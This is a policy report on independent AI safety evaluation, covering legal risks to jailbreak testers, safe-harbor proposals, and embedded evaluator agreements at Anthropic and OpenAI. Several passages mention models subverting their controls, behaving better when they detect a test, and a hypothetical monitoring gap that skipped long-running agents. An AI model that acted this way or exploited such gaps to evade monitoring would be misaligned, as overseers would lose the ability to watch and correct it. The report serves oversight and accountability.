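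The company could also claim breach of contract. There is no well-known case of a frontier AI company suing a good-faith safety tester on this ground, but OpenAI's consumer terms send most disputes to private arbitration, so a claim against an individual might never become public. The company would have to show that the breach cost it money. The nonprofit paid for its queries, and a court may well refuse to make it compensate the company for losing customers who read accurate findings. A lawsuit is therefore unlikely, but a threatening letter costs very little and might stop a small organization.

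A company would find it even harder to win a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. The act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorization or goes beyond the access they have. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States*, ruling that people don't violate it merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. A paying customer who types a clever prompt would therefore have a good defense. The nonprofit would be at greater risk if it opened a new account after a ban, because the company would have clearly withdrawn its permission.

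Still, companies have called this kind of testing hacking. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT to produce its evidence. Criminal charges are a smaller worry because the Justice Department's policy since 2022 has been not to charge good-faith security researchers, though testing for biased or dangerous answers may not count as security research.

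Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act may also restrict researchers. It prohibits breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software, but the government can grant exemptions every three years. AI researchers asked for one to test generative models for harmful output, such as biased or sexually explicit content. Opponents said the request was too broad and premature. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, supported an exemption and gave weight to academics who said the law had discouraged their work.

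In October 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI security research from Section 1201, and the Librarian of Congress accepted its advice. The office found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their platforms, so an exemption would not help. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), an official at the office said the decision was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy."

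The Copyright Office denied the exemption, but its reasoning still helps researchers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the office made clear that three common techniques do not in themselves violate Section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban and getting around query limits. Breaking encryption to reach a model probably still would, unless the purpose was security research. The nonprofit in the example doesn't break encryption, so copyright law poses little risk to it.

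A research organization would face greater legal risk if it tested whether an image generator produces sexual images of children. Producing such images can be a crime whatever the purpose, and an AI company can't exempt researchers from criminal law.

### The safe-harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues worried more about research that never happens than about lawsuits. In informal discussions, the 23 authors and their colleagues described researchers who waited for someone else to go first, or chose milder attacks because they did not know how a company would react. Some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programs.

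This is thin evidence for the size of the problem because, as the paper acknowledges, it comes from people who did the research anyway and leaves out anyone the risks deterred entirely. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group, told the Copyright Office that the large number of signatures on an open letter asking for protection showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect." The signatures show that many researchers want protection, but not how many of the signers had dropped a project.

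The proposal has two parts. Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue or threaten good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It agrees to treat their work as authorized under the anti-hacking law, not to bring claims under Section 1201, and to waive any of its terms that would prohibit the research. If someone else sues, the company will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

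Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbor was that a company not have sole power to judge a researcher's good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbors for security research but reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher deserved protection. A company with that power can withdraw protection from anyone whose findings it dislikes.

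The technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers, and would not limit research because it might hurt the company's interests. It would also set up an independent review of research proposals and a transparent appeals process, and would restore accounts it had wrongly suspended.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems a company had put in scope, promptly report the vulnerabilities they found, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also have to avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. A researcher who came across other people's private data would have to stop, report it and delete any copies.

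One objection to a safe harbor is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection depends on what someone did, which a court can examine afterward. A person who extracted instructions for a weapon and passed them on would have broken the rules and could not use the safe harbor as a defense. This is a good answer for lawsuits, since they come after the event anyway.

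After-the-fact review works less well for account suspensions. A company must decide whether to cut off a suspicious user while the questions are still coming in, and an appeal weeks later doesn't undo the harm if the user turns out to be dangerous. The paper therefore also suggests that universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance, give them access through the institution's own API keys and take responsibility for misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who use Meta's social media data.

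Advance vetting seems right for tests that involve pathogens but excessive for tests of whether a chatbot is biased. It also brings back some of the gatekeeping that the proposal was meant to end. Longpre and colleagues warn that it would have severe limitations if companies accepted only a few partners or excluded their critics.

### What companies and governments have adopted

Before the paper was published, OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to "academic model safety research," although the authors thought the scope was still somewhat ambiguous.

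In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty program for safety problems that are not conventional security flaws. It rewards researchers who show, for example, that an attacker's text can hijack a user's AI agent in at least half of attempts. The program excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, including biological risk, which researchers must apply to join. DIGIT reported that the public program rewarded two findings in its first few days, paying an average of $500. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many forbidden questions.

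Bounties are useful for finding individual attacks that a company can fix. But the nonprofit wants to know how often a model fails, perhaps in comparison with a competitor's model, and no company pays a bounty for that.

Longpre and a larger group of colleagues then addressed how researchers should report the problems they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) compares AI with software security, where researchers have long had standard ways to report a flaw. The paper recommends a standard report form, clear rules for researchers, and company disclosure programs that cover far more than security flaws and protect the people who submit reports. It also proposes a central body to pass each report to everyone affected, because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed.

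In January 2026 the bug-bounty platform HackerOne published a safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorized and not to take legal action over it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. This is close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it protects evaluators a company has given access to, and signing is voluntary.

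US researchers have received mostly statements of support. The Justice Department wrote to the Copyright Office to support protecting AI research, and by late 2024 it was considering how to protect people who report AI flaws under the anti-hacking law. The Federation of American Scientists has urged Congress to promote independent AI safety research. The Copyright Office is now preparing the exemptions that will run from October 2027 to October 2030. In its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the office says it intends to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions, which should preserve the one for security research.

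### Lawsuits and subpoenas

The documented harm to people who test AI models has so far been mostly suspended accounts. Lawsuits remain mostly a fear for them, but researchers who study social media have faced both. In July 2023, X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech on X. The company said the nonprofit had violated X's terms of service by using a tool to scrape posts, and it called the reports a "scare campaign," according to Courthouse News. It also blamed the nonprofit for "tens of millions of dollars" in lost advertising, YubaNet reported.

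The digital rights group EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union argued to the court that X had presented a defamation claim it could not win as a breach of contract. To win a defamation case, X would have had to show that the reports were false. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit on March 25, 2024, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)* (2024). He also granted the nonprofit's motion under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants quickly end suits that target their speech.

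An AI company that sued over a critical safety test would probably have the same difficulty. If its main loss was customers who left after reading accurate findings, it would be asking a court to punish the publication rather than the breach. But the decision came from a single trial judge, and X appealed. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* described a hearing in fall 2026 at which one appeals judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. Those questions did not decide the appeal, and by then the case had lasted more than three years.

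X also changed its terms in November 2024 to charge anyone who collects more than a million posts in a day $15,000 per million. With this fixed charge, the company might not have to prove a loss. OpenAI's consumer terms contain no such charge, but an AI company could add one, which would make a test with a very large number of queries much riskier.

Defending a lawsuit can cost millions of dollars, which would close most of the organizations that test AI models. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, was another of X's targets. After it reported that advertisements on X had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts, X and its foreign subsidiaries sued it in three jurisdictions. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, Media Matters asked a California court to stop the case in Ireland because X's terms of service specify where disputes should be heard. It won an order against the foreign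 suits, but an appeals court overturned the order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that Media Matters said it had already spent millions of dollars.

Nonprofits also have a somewhat weaker defense in California's federal courts than they did when X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate. *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal From Denials of California Anti-SLAPP* (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2025 ruling that a defendant who loses an anti-SLAPP motion can no longer appeal immediately. A researcher whose motion failed might have to pay for the rest of the case before a higher court reviewed the denial.

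OpenAI put pressure on some of its critics without suing them. In 2025 it was defending a lawsuit by Musk over its plan to restructure, and it used the case to subpoena documents from several nonprofits that had criticized it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home in August. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then campaigning for the bill that became California's AI safety law. Calvin accused OpenAI of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

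The Midas Project, the watchdog group, also received a subpoena. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had asked for the group's communications with journalists, congressional offices, former employees and others about the restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was secretly funding or coordinating the groups that opposed the company. Encode and The Midas Project both said they had no funding from him.

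OpenAI had a fair reason to ask about Musk's money, since an opponent in court might well pay others to campaign for him. It's much harder to see why the company needed Calvin's messages to legislators about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

The nonprofits were criticizing OpenAI's structure and policies, and none of them received a subpoena for testing a model. But Johnston said that insurers later refused to cover The Midas Project against lawsuits over its publications, and that one insurer cited the dispute with OpenAI.

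## Who decides what evaluators may see and publish?

An invited evaluator doesn't risk having its account suspended, but it can see and publish only what its agreement with the company allows. Until recently, these agreements usually covered one model for a few weeks, or one report. In September 2026, two chief executives promised much more access, saying their companies would admit embedded evaluators, which are outside organizations whose staff work on a company's premises and systems.

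### The September pledges

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that every frontier AI company give an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access" to internal tools, data and staff, close to what the company's own safety researchers have. In the passage that Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Amodei wanted the team to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trained them. He suggested METR for the role and committed Anthropic to the plan immediately, whether or not other companies joined.

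By September 12, details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed AI researchers, and a rival of OpenAI had just made a popular commitment. Sam Altman promised that day that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

On September 29, six AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the accord leaves room for later federal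 legislation. President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The accord covers more companies than the two chief executives' promises but commits them to less. As Anthropic describes it, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could arguably keep that pledge by letting outsiders test one finished model for two weeks, as several companies already did.

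### Why a finished model is not enough

On the day of the accord, Apollo Research published its case for embedded evaluators. It cited the dangers of internal deployment, weak company procedures, and evaluation awareness, in which a model that detects a test may behave better than usual.

An evaluator with only the finished model can make its tests more realistic, but it can't compare the results with how the model behaves when it is working for the company and has no reason to suspect a test. Someone inside the company could read transcripts of that work. They could also test checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training, to find out when a bad tendency appeared and what the training was rewarding at the time.

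Apollo had an interest in the argument because it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the Hugging Face attack supports the argument well, since the attack came mostly from an unreleased prototype. The argument doesn't settle how much access is enough. A company could accept all of it and still call an evaluator embedded after providing only a desk, three checkpoints and a folder of transcripts.

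### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16 and called them a first phase.

| Agreement | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Six METR staff; no company veto over publication |
| OpenAI with Apollo | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six Apollo staff for four months; two public reports |
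| OpenAI with METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| OpenAI with Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI with Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The Anthropic agreement has the widest scope. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplied the team with equipment and workspace. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) adds that METR can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work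 on alignment.

OpenAI instead gave each organization a separate question. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls, that strong tests do not elicit attempts to do so, that models have made no such attempts during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. According to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will get selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training changes, and behavior flagged by OpenAI's monitors for the first stage. METR will get samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the one training run. The two sides have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

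Narrow questions have some merit, because six people can't inspect a whole frontier AI company in four months, and evidence could disprove a claim as specific as "training did not incentivize subversion." But OpenAI had to agree to the questions, and METR's first assessment would not cover a fault in a smaller training run, for example.

Goodfire's agreement is mainly meant to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs, so it is hardly an audit, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought it looked like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but writing mainly for the company's engineers is a different job from reporting to the public.

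The companies also control who gets access and whom they can talk to. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee before the pilot, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Any company would vet people before giving them access to unreleased models, but it could also use the screening to keep out a critic.

Apollo's staff can speak freely only with OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

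METR and Transluce differ less in funding than in access. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and Transluce takes none for its pilot, though OpenAI will pay for the pilot's computing and provide devices and a workspace.

Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so someone with authority over the company will know what OpenAI removed. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure, and Transluce has not described any way to appeal to someone outside it.

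If Anthropic redacts information, METR's recourse is to describe the redaction publicly and say whether it was justified, without revealing the information itself.

### Redactions, vetoes and models the public never sees

A redaction right is a company's contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's report before publication, and a veto is the power to stop the report altogether. Anthropic gave up its veto in the October agreement. Five days later, Jurkovic and colleagues published a critical review of Anthropic's misalignment case. Anthropic still had a veto over that review because METR had begun the work under the old terms.

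Anthropic also promised to limit redactions to narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, material covered by attorney-client privilege and details of how its models are built. In METR's November study of research at Anthropic, the company could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It is not yet clear whether the narrow categories will let METR publish much more.

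OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. This condition is useful but hard to enforce, because much of a company's embarrassing information is also confidential, so OpenAI could usually give an acceptable reason for removing it.

Redactions are not always severe. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had left out: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers could accept that fairly easily because they knew what kind of material was missing.

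Transluce has accepted a more serious restriction. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. If it had been studying the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, it could have reported the danger to the Safety and Security Committee but not to the public. The restriction does not appear to apply to all four organizations, since one of Apollo's two reports will cover internal deployment.

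All these evaluators kept some right to disclose the limits on their work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its pilot. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a disclosure standard for evaluators. This right is a small concession for a company, but it prevents a heavily restricted assessment from passing as a thorough one.

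### One finding, from discovery to publication

Attestation is a company's formal confirmation of a fact its employees told an evaluator. Apollo agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. The details below are invented, but the rules are the ones Apollo accepted.

Suppose an evaluator is checking whether a company's models have tried to subvert their controls during internal use. In the second week, an approved engineer mentions over lunch that the monitoring software had a fault in October. For 19 days it skipped every agent that ran for more than 12 hours. The fault matters because the company's claim that it saw no subversion covers only the agents it was watching, and the ones it missed had the most time to do something they shouldn't.

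The evaluator can't publish the engineer's remark, so it looks for other evidence. If the monitoring records it can access show no checks on long runs during those 19 days, it no longer needs the remark. If those records begin in November, it asks the company for an attestation.

The company might confirm the fault, or it might correct the account, perhaps by showing that a second monitor the engineer didn't know about covered the long runs. The possibility of such a correction is the best argument for attestation. Employees misremember things and comment on systems they don't work on, so an evaluator that published a lunchtime remark as fact would sometimes be wrong.

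The company might also refuse an attestation. The evaluator could then publish the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions about monitoring. Readers would know that someone inside the company had said something relevant, but not what it was, so they couldn't tell a 19-day gap from a trivial one.

Suppose the company confirms the fault. The evaluator writes in its draft that monitoring skipped agents running longer than 12 hours, and that this lasted 19 days and affected 3% of all runs. The company asks to redact the 12-hour limit because it could help someone evade a similar monitor, and the 3% figure because it would help competitors estimate how heavily the company uses agents. Both are respectable reasons, and neither is that the finding is unfavorable to the company.

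The public report says that the company did not monitor some of its agents for 19 days in October, that the company redacted the cause and the proportion of agents affected, and that the evaluator considered the proportion important. Readers can't tell whether the proportion was closer to 3% or 30%, so they have to rely on whatever the evaluator says about how serious the gap was.

Under the terms Anthropic described, METR could also say that it thought a redaction was unjustified. A company that had promised to redact only narrow categories of information would have to explain which category covered a percentage. Under Transluce's terms, the public would not hear about the fault if it had affected only an internal model.

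When the evaluator asks the company to confirm the fault, the engineer also risks being identified, because the company learns that somebody mentioned it. If only four people knew about the fault, it won't be difficult to guess who did.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI employees had a recent reason to think about this because the company said on October 9, five weeks before it announced its pilot, that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

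OpenAI said it fired the three for a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

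Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing what they regard as safety work, such as telling an evaluator something it needs to know. Without seeing the messages and the policies, outsiders can't judge how serious the breach was, or whether OpenAI would have punished a similar breach unrelated to safety.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who was right. Someone who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, and isn't sure which conversations with METR are acceptable, will probably say less. OpenAI's written rules for its pilot might help here, because an approved employee knows that speaking to an assessor is permitted. But they don't help an employee who isn't on the list and has noticed something alarming, because that person can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

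### Does OpenAI's pilot keep Altman's promise?

Altman promised employee-level access, but by any ordinary reading of that phrase, OpenAI has not yet provided it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who helped find the DseWiki message board and founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

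Von Arx also complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. This affects what an evaluator thinks to ask, because employees might mention in a chat that monitoring broke last night, while a formal document describes how it is supposed to work. Talking with employees helps in the same way. "They help you find your blind spots," Von Arx said of them.

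Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable. He was more generous himself. He thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners for valuable work that nobody had forced it to commission, but that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. He also noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the promise of September 12. The accord is much easier to satisfy, so citing it made the pilot look compliant when it had fallen short.

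Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, defended the company's approach to NPR, saying it was opening up some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models and had picked the ones that mattered most for checking its main safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they have learned informally.

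The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but a weaker reason for the particular restrictions, because Anthropic had no standard to follow either and had announced broader access a month earlier. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not finalized the details. Altman's promise seems unfulfilled for now, though it is too early to say he has abandoned it.

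Access alone would not make the evaluations good. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

### The companies' case for limits

Companies give trade secrets as their main reason for withholding information. In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic why it had redacted so much of METR's study. Pip White (2026), who runs Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, repeated on December 4 that the redacted information could help competitors speed up. She declined to give the committee the unredacted report. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues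 to assess.

The argument is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because Anthropic wants the industry to slow down and would be acting oddly if it published instructions for going faster. But the redactions also protect its lead over competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. The argument is also a better reason to hide the evidence from competitors than from a legislature. A parliamentary committee might be able to read the report in confidence, although Anthropic would have to trust every member and official who saw it.

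Anthropic currently lets six people from a small American nonprofit see evidence that it withholds from elected legislators investigating the same question.

Another reason is misuse. A detailed account of how agents can escape a company's monitoring could help an attacker, or might end up in the next model's training data. This reason is persuasive but usually temporary, because a company can fix the flaw and then allow publication. OpenAI has included responsible disclosure periods in its protocols for the pilot, which suggests it accepts the distinction between delaying information and suppressing it.

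The companies also have to consider whether evaluators can protect confidential information. An organization with access to several companies' unreleased models is an attractive target for thieves, and it has far less money for security than its clients do. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and used it to spend a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake.

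METR and its security consultants believe the attackers saw no sensitive information in either case. METR still called the incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. METR deserves credit for publishing them, since a company deciding whether to trust it with an unreleased model could easily hold them against it.

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only one project team can see. When a company gives it an unreleased model, METR assigns an animal codename, such as "playful-panda," and staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it refers to. Only the researchers working on that evaluation can run the model or read its output, and they use approved devices and a private copy of METR's software.

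New METR employees practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a revealing meeting title on the screen outside a conference room, a bet on a public prediction market, or an admission that METR lacks access to some model, which lets a listener work out by elimination which models it can access. METR also keeps a log of slips and reviews them.

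These rules protect the companies, but they also limit what METR's experts can tell the public outside their formal reports. Staff may comment on a company only if public information fully supports the comment. Except in official communications, they should also avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company has anything close to a certain ability. So a METR researcher who had seen something worrying in a confidential evaluation couldn't hint at it in an interview. The rule is probably necessary, because few companies would admit evaluators who talked freely about what they saw, but it makes the terms of the formal reports more important.

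Security is a good argument for having evaluators work inside the company. If METR's staff use Anthropic's laptops in Anthropic's offices, much of the sensitive data never has to reach METR's servers, so an attacker who broke into them would find less. Security is a weaker argument for most of the other limits in OpenAI's pilot. Speaking to an unapproved employee doesn't make an assessor on a company computer more likely to lose data, and a ban on publishing results about internal models protects OpenAI from competitors and embarrassment rather than from theft.

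### Who can end the arrangement

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work alongside employees in large banks. Gyges objected that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, while METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion." He also argued that presenting METR as a meaningful check looked like an attempt to evade oversight.

The accusation of bad faith seems unfair. Anthropic gave up its veto and let METR say publicly when a redaction was unjustified. Both would be strange choices for a company that only wanted the appearance of oversight. But Gyges is right about METR's authority. A bank supervisor's access rests on law, and a bank that withheld documents would risk a penalty. If Anthropic withheld documents from METR, METR could do little more than write about it.

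A public commitment gives an evaluator some protection. Amodei made his commitment in public and named METR, so journalists and legislators would notice if Anthropic expelled METR after a harsh report. That would seriously harm Anthropic, at least while AI safety is getting so much attention. But a company could reduce access more quietly by taking longer to answer requests, narrowing the next assessment, or letting a pilot expire and inviting another evaluator.

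METR has acknowledged that its reliance on good relationships with AI companies affected its judgment calls in its spring study of four of them. No company had to threaten METR for this to happen, because an organization that wants to see the next model has a reason to choose the milder of two defensible sentences. Readers cannot tell how often METR did so.

Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI began in early December and will end around the middle of January. OpenAI will then receive an advance copy of Transluce's report and can ask for redactions. At about the same time, the two sides are due to settle how much Transluce may see in its next, deeper assessment.

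## Who funds the evaluators, and how independent are they?

An evaluator with full control over its report can still have reasons to go easy on a company. It might need the company's money or computing power, or its staff might hope to work there. After Amodei suggested METR as a watchdog inside Anthropic, several critics argued that such ties made evaluators unfit for the role. The evaluators had disclosed many of the ties themselves, so the dispute is mostly about whether the ties disqualify them.

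### Where the money comes from

METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies. In August 2026, it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. By comparison, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) suggested in late 2025 that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put its share at about $17 million of the $38 million for a joint project with the research organization RAND.

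METR's other named donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK AI Security Institute has also supported it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

METR has become stricter about whose donations it accepts. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an earlier forum post that METR was open to gifts from AI company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees." This is an improvement, because the old rule could have let people with a stake in the companies METR tests provide almost half its funding.

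According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market rate. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome and takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. These rules make it hard for a company to buy a particular result. But a company that dislikes one evaluation can hire someone else for the next, and Apollo would then lose income as well as access.

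Apollo's monitoring software creates a less obvious conflict of interest. In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo is examining, among other things, whether OpenAI would notice a model trying to subvert the company's controls. A finding that OpenAI monitors its models badly would help advertise Apollo's software. If OpenAI became a customer, Apollo would have a reason to be lenient, and the arrangement might break the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies. These are only possibilities, but they show that a conflict of interest can make an evaluator too harsh as well as too lenient.

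Transluce, like METR, is a nonprofit and takes no payment for its current work inside a company. Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI, is a startup whose investors include Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. It isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but an investor in a single funding round usually doesn't.

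Much of the money in this field comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *Funders*, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, lists more than $34 million from Coefficient since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient's main funders are also investors in Anthropic, according to Gyges, who writes the newsletter *Very Sane AI*. METR doesn't name Coefficient among its donors, but Gyges reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient had funded.

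### Five kinds of dependence

People who call an evaluator "captured" may mean quite different things. There is at least one documented case of each of these:

| Dependence | Documented case | Safeguard or response |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Apollo generally asks companies to pay market rates | Payment can't depend on the result |
| Free computing | OpenAI gave about $400,000 of credit for the Hugging Face investigation | The investigators disclosed it |
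| Donors with stakes in AI companies | METR received $10 million through RAND from a funder whose main donors invested in Anthropic | METR's published ban on gifts covers companies' employees but doesn't mention investors |
| Staff moving between evaluator and company | A METR evaluator discussed a job with Anthropic around the time of METR's study there | A colleague without the conflict reviewed the work |
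| Personal ties | One of the Hugging Face investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation | METR said he joined after the investigation ended |

Gyges thinks METR's refusal of cash means little while it accepts tokens, since tokens are the main product these companies sell. He is sure METR would never resell them, but they are worth a lot of money, which makes them a subsidy. They probably give the companies little leverage, though, because an organization that has just raised $71 million could buy a good deal of computing on public models. It can't buy access to an unreleased model unless the company agrees.

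In connection with its study of how fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, METR disclosed that one team member had talked to the company about a role, received an offer and turned it down, Bot Mutiny reports. Someone who hopes for a job offer has a reason to avoid annoying the people who would make it, and a reviewer who checks the finished analysis may not notice a question that person chose not to ask.

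It's harder to say which way any bias would have pushed the result. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which might please investors but alarm regulators. METR also criticized Anthropic's public description of its speed-up, which probably wouldn't help METR get hired. There was a clear opportunity for bias in this case, but there is no good evidence that it occurred.

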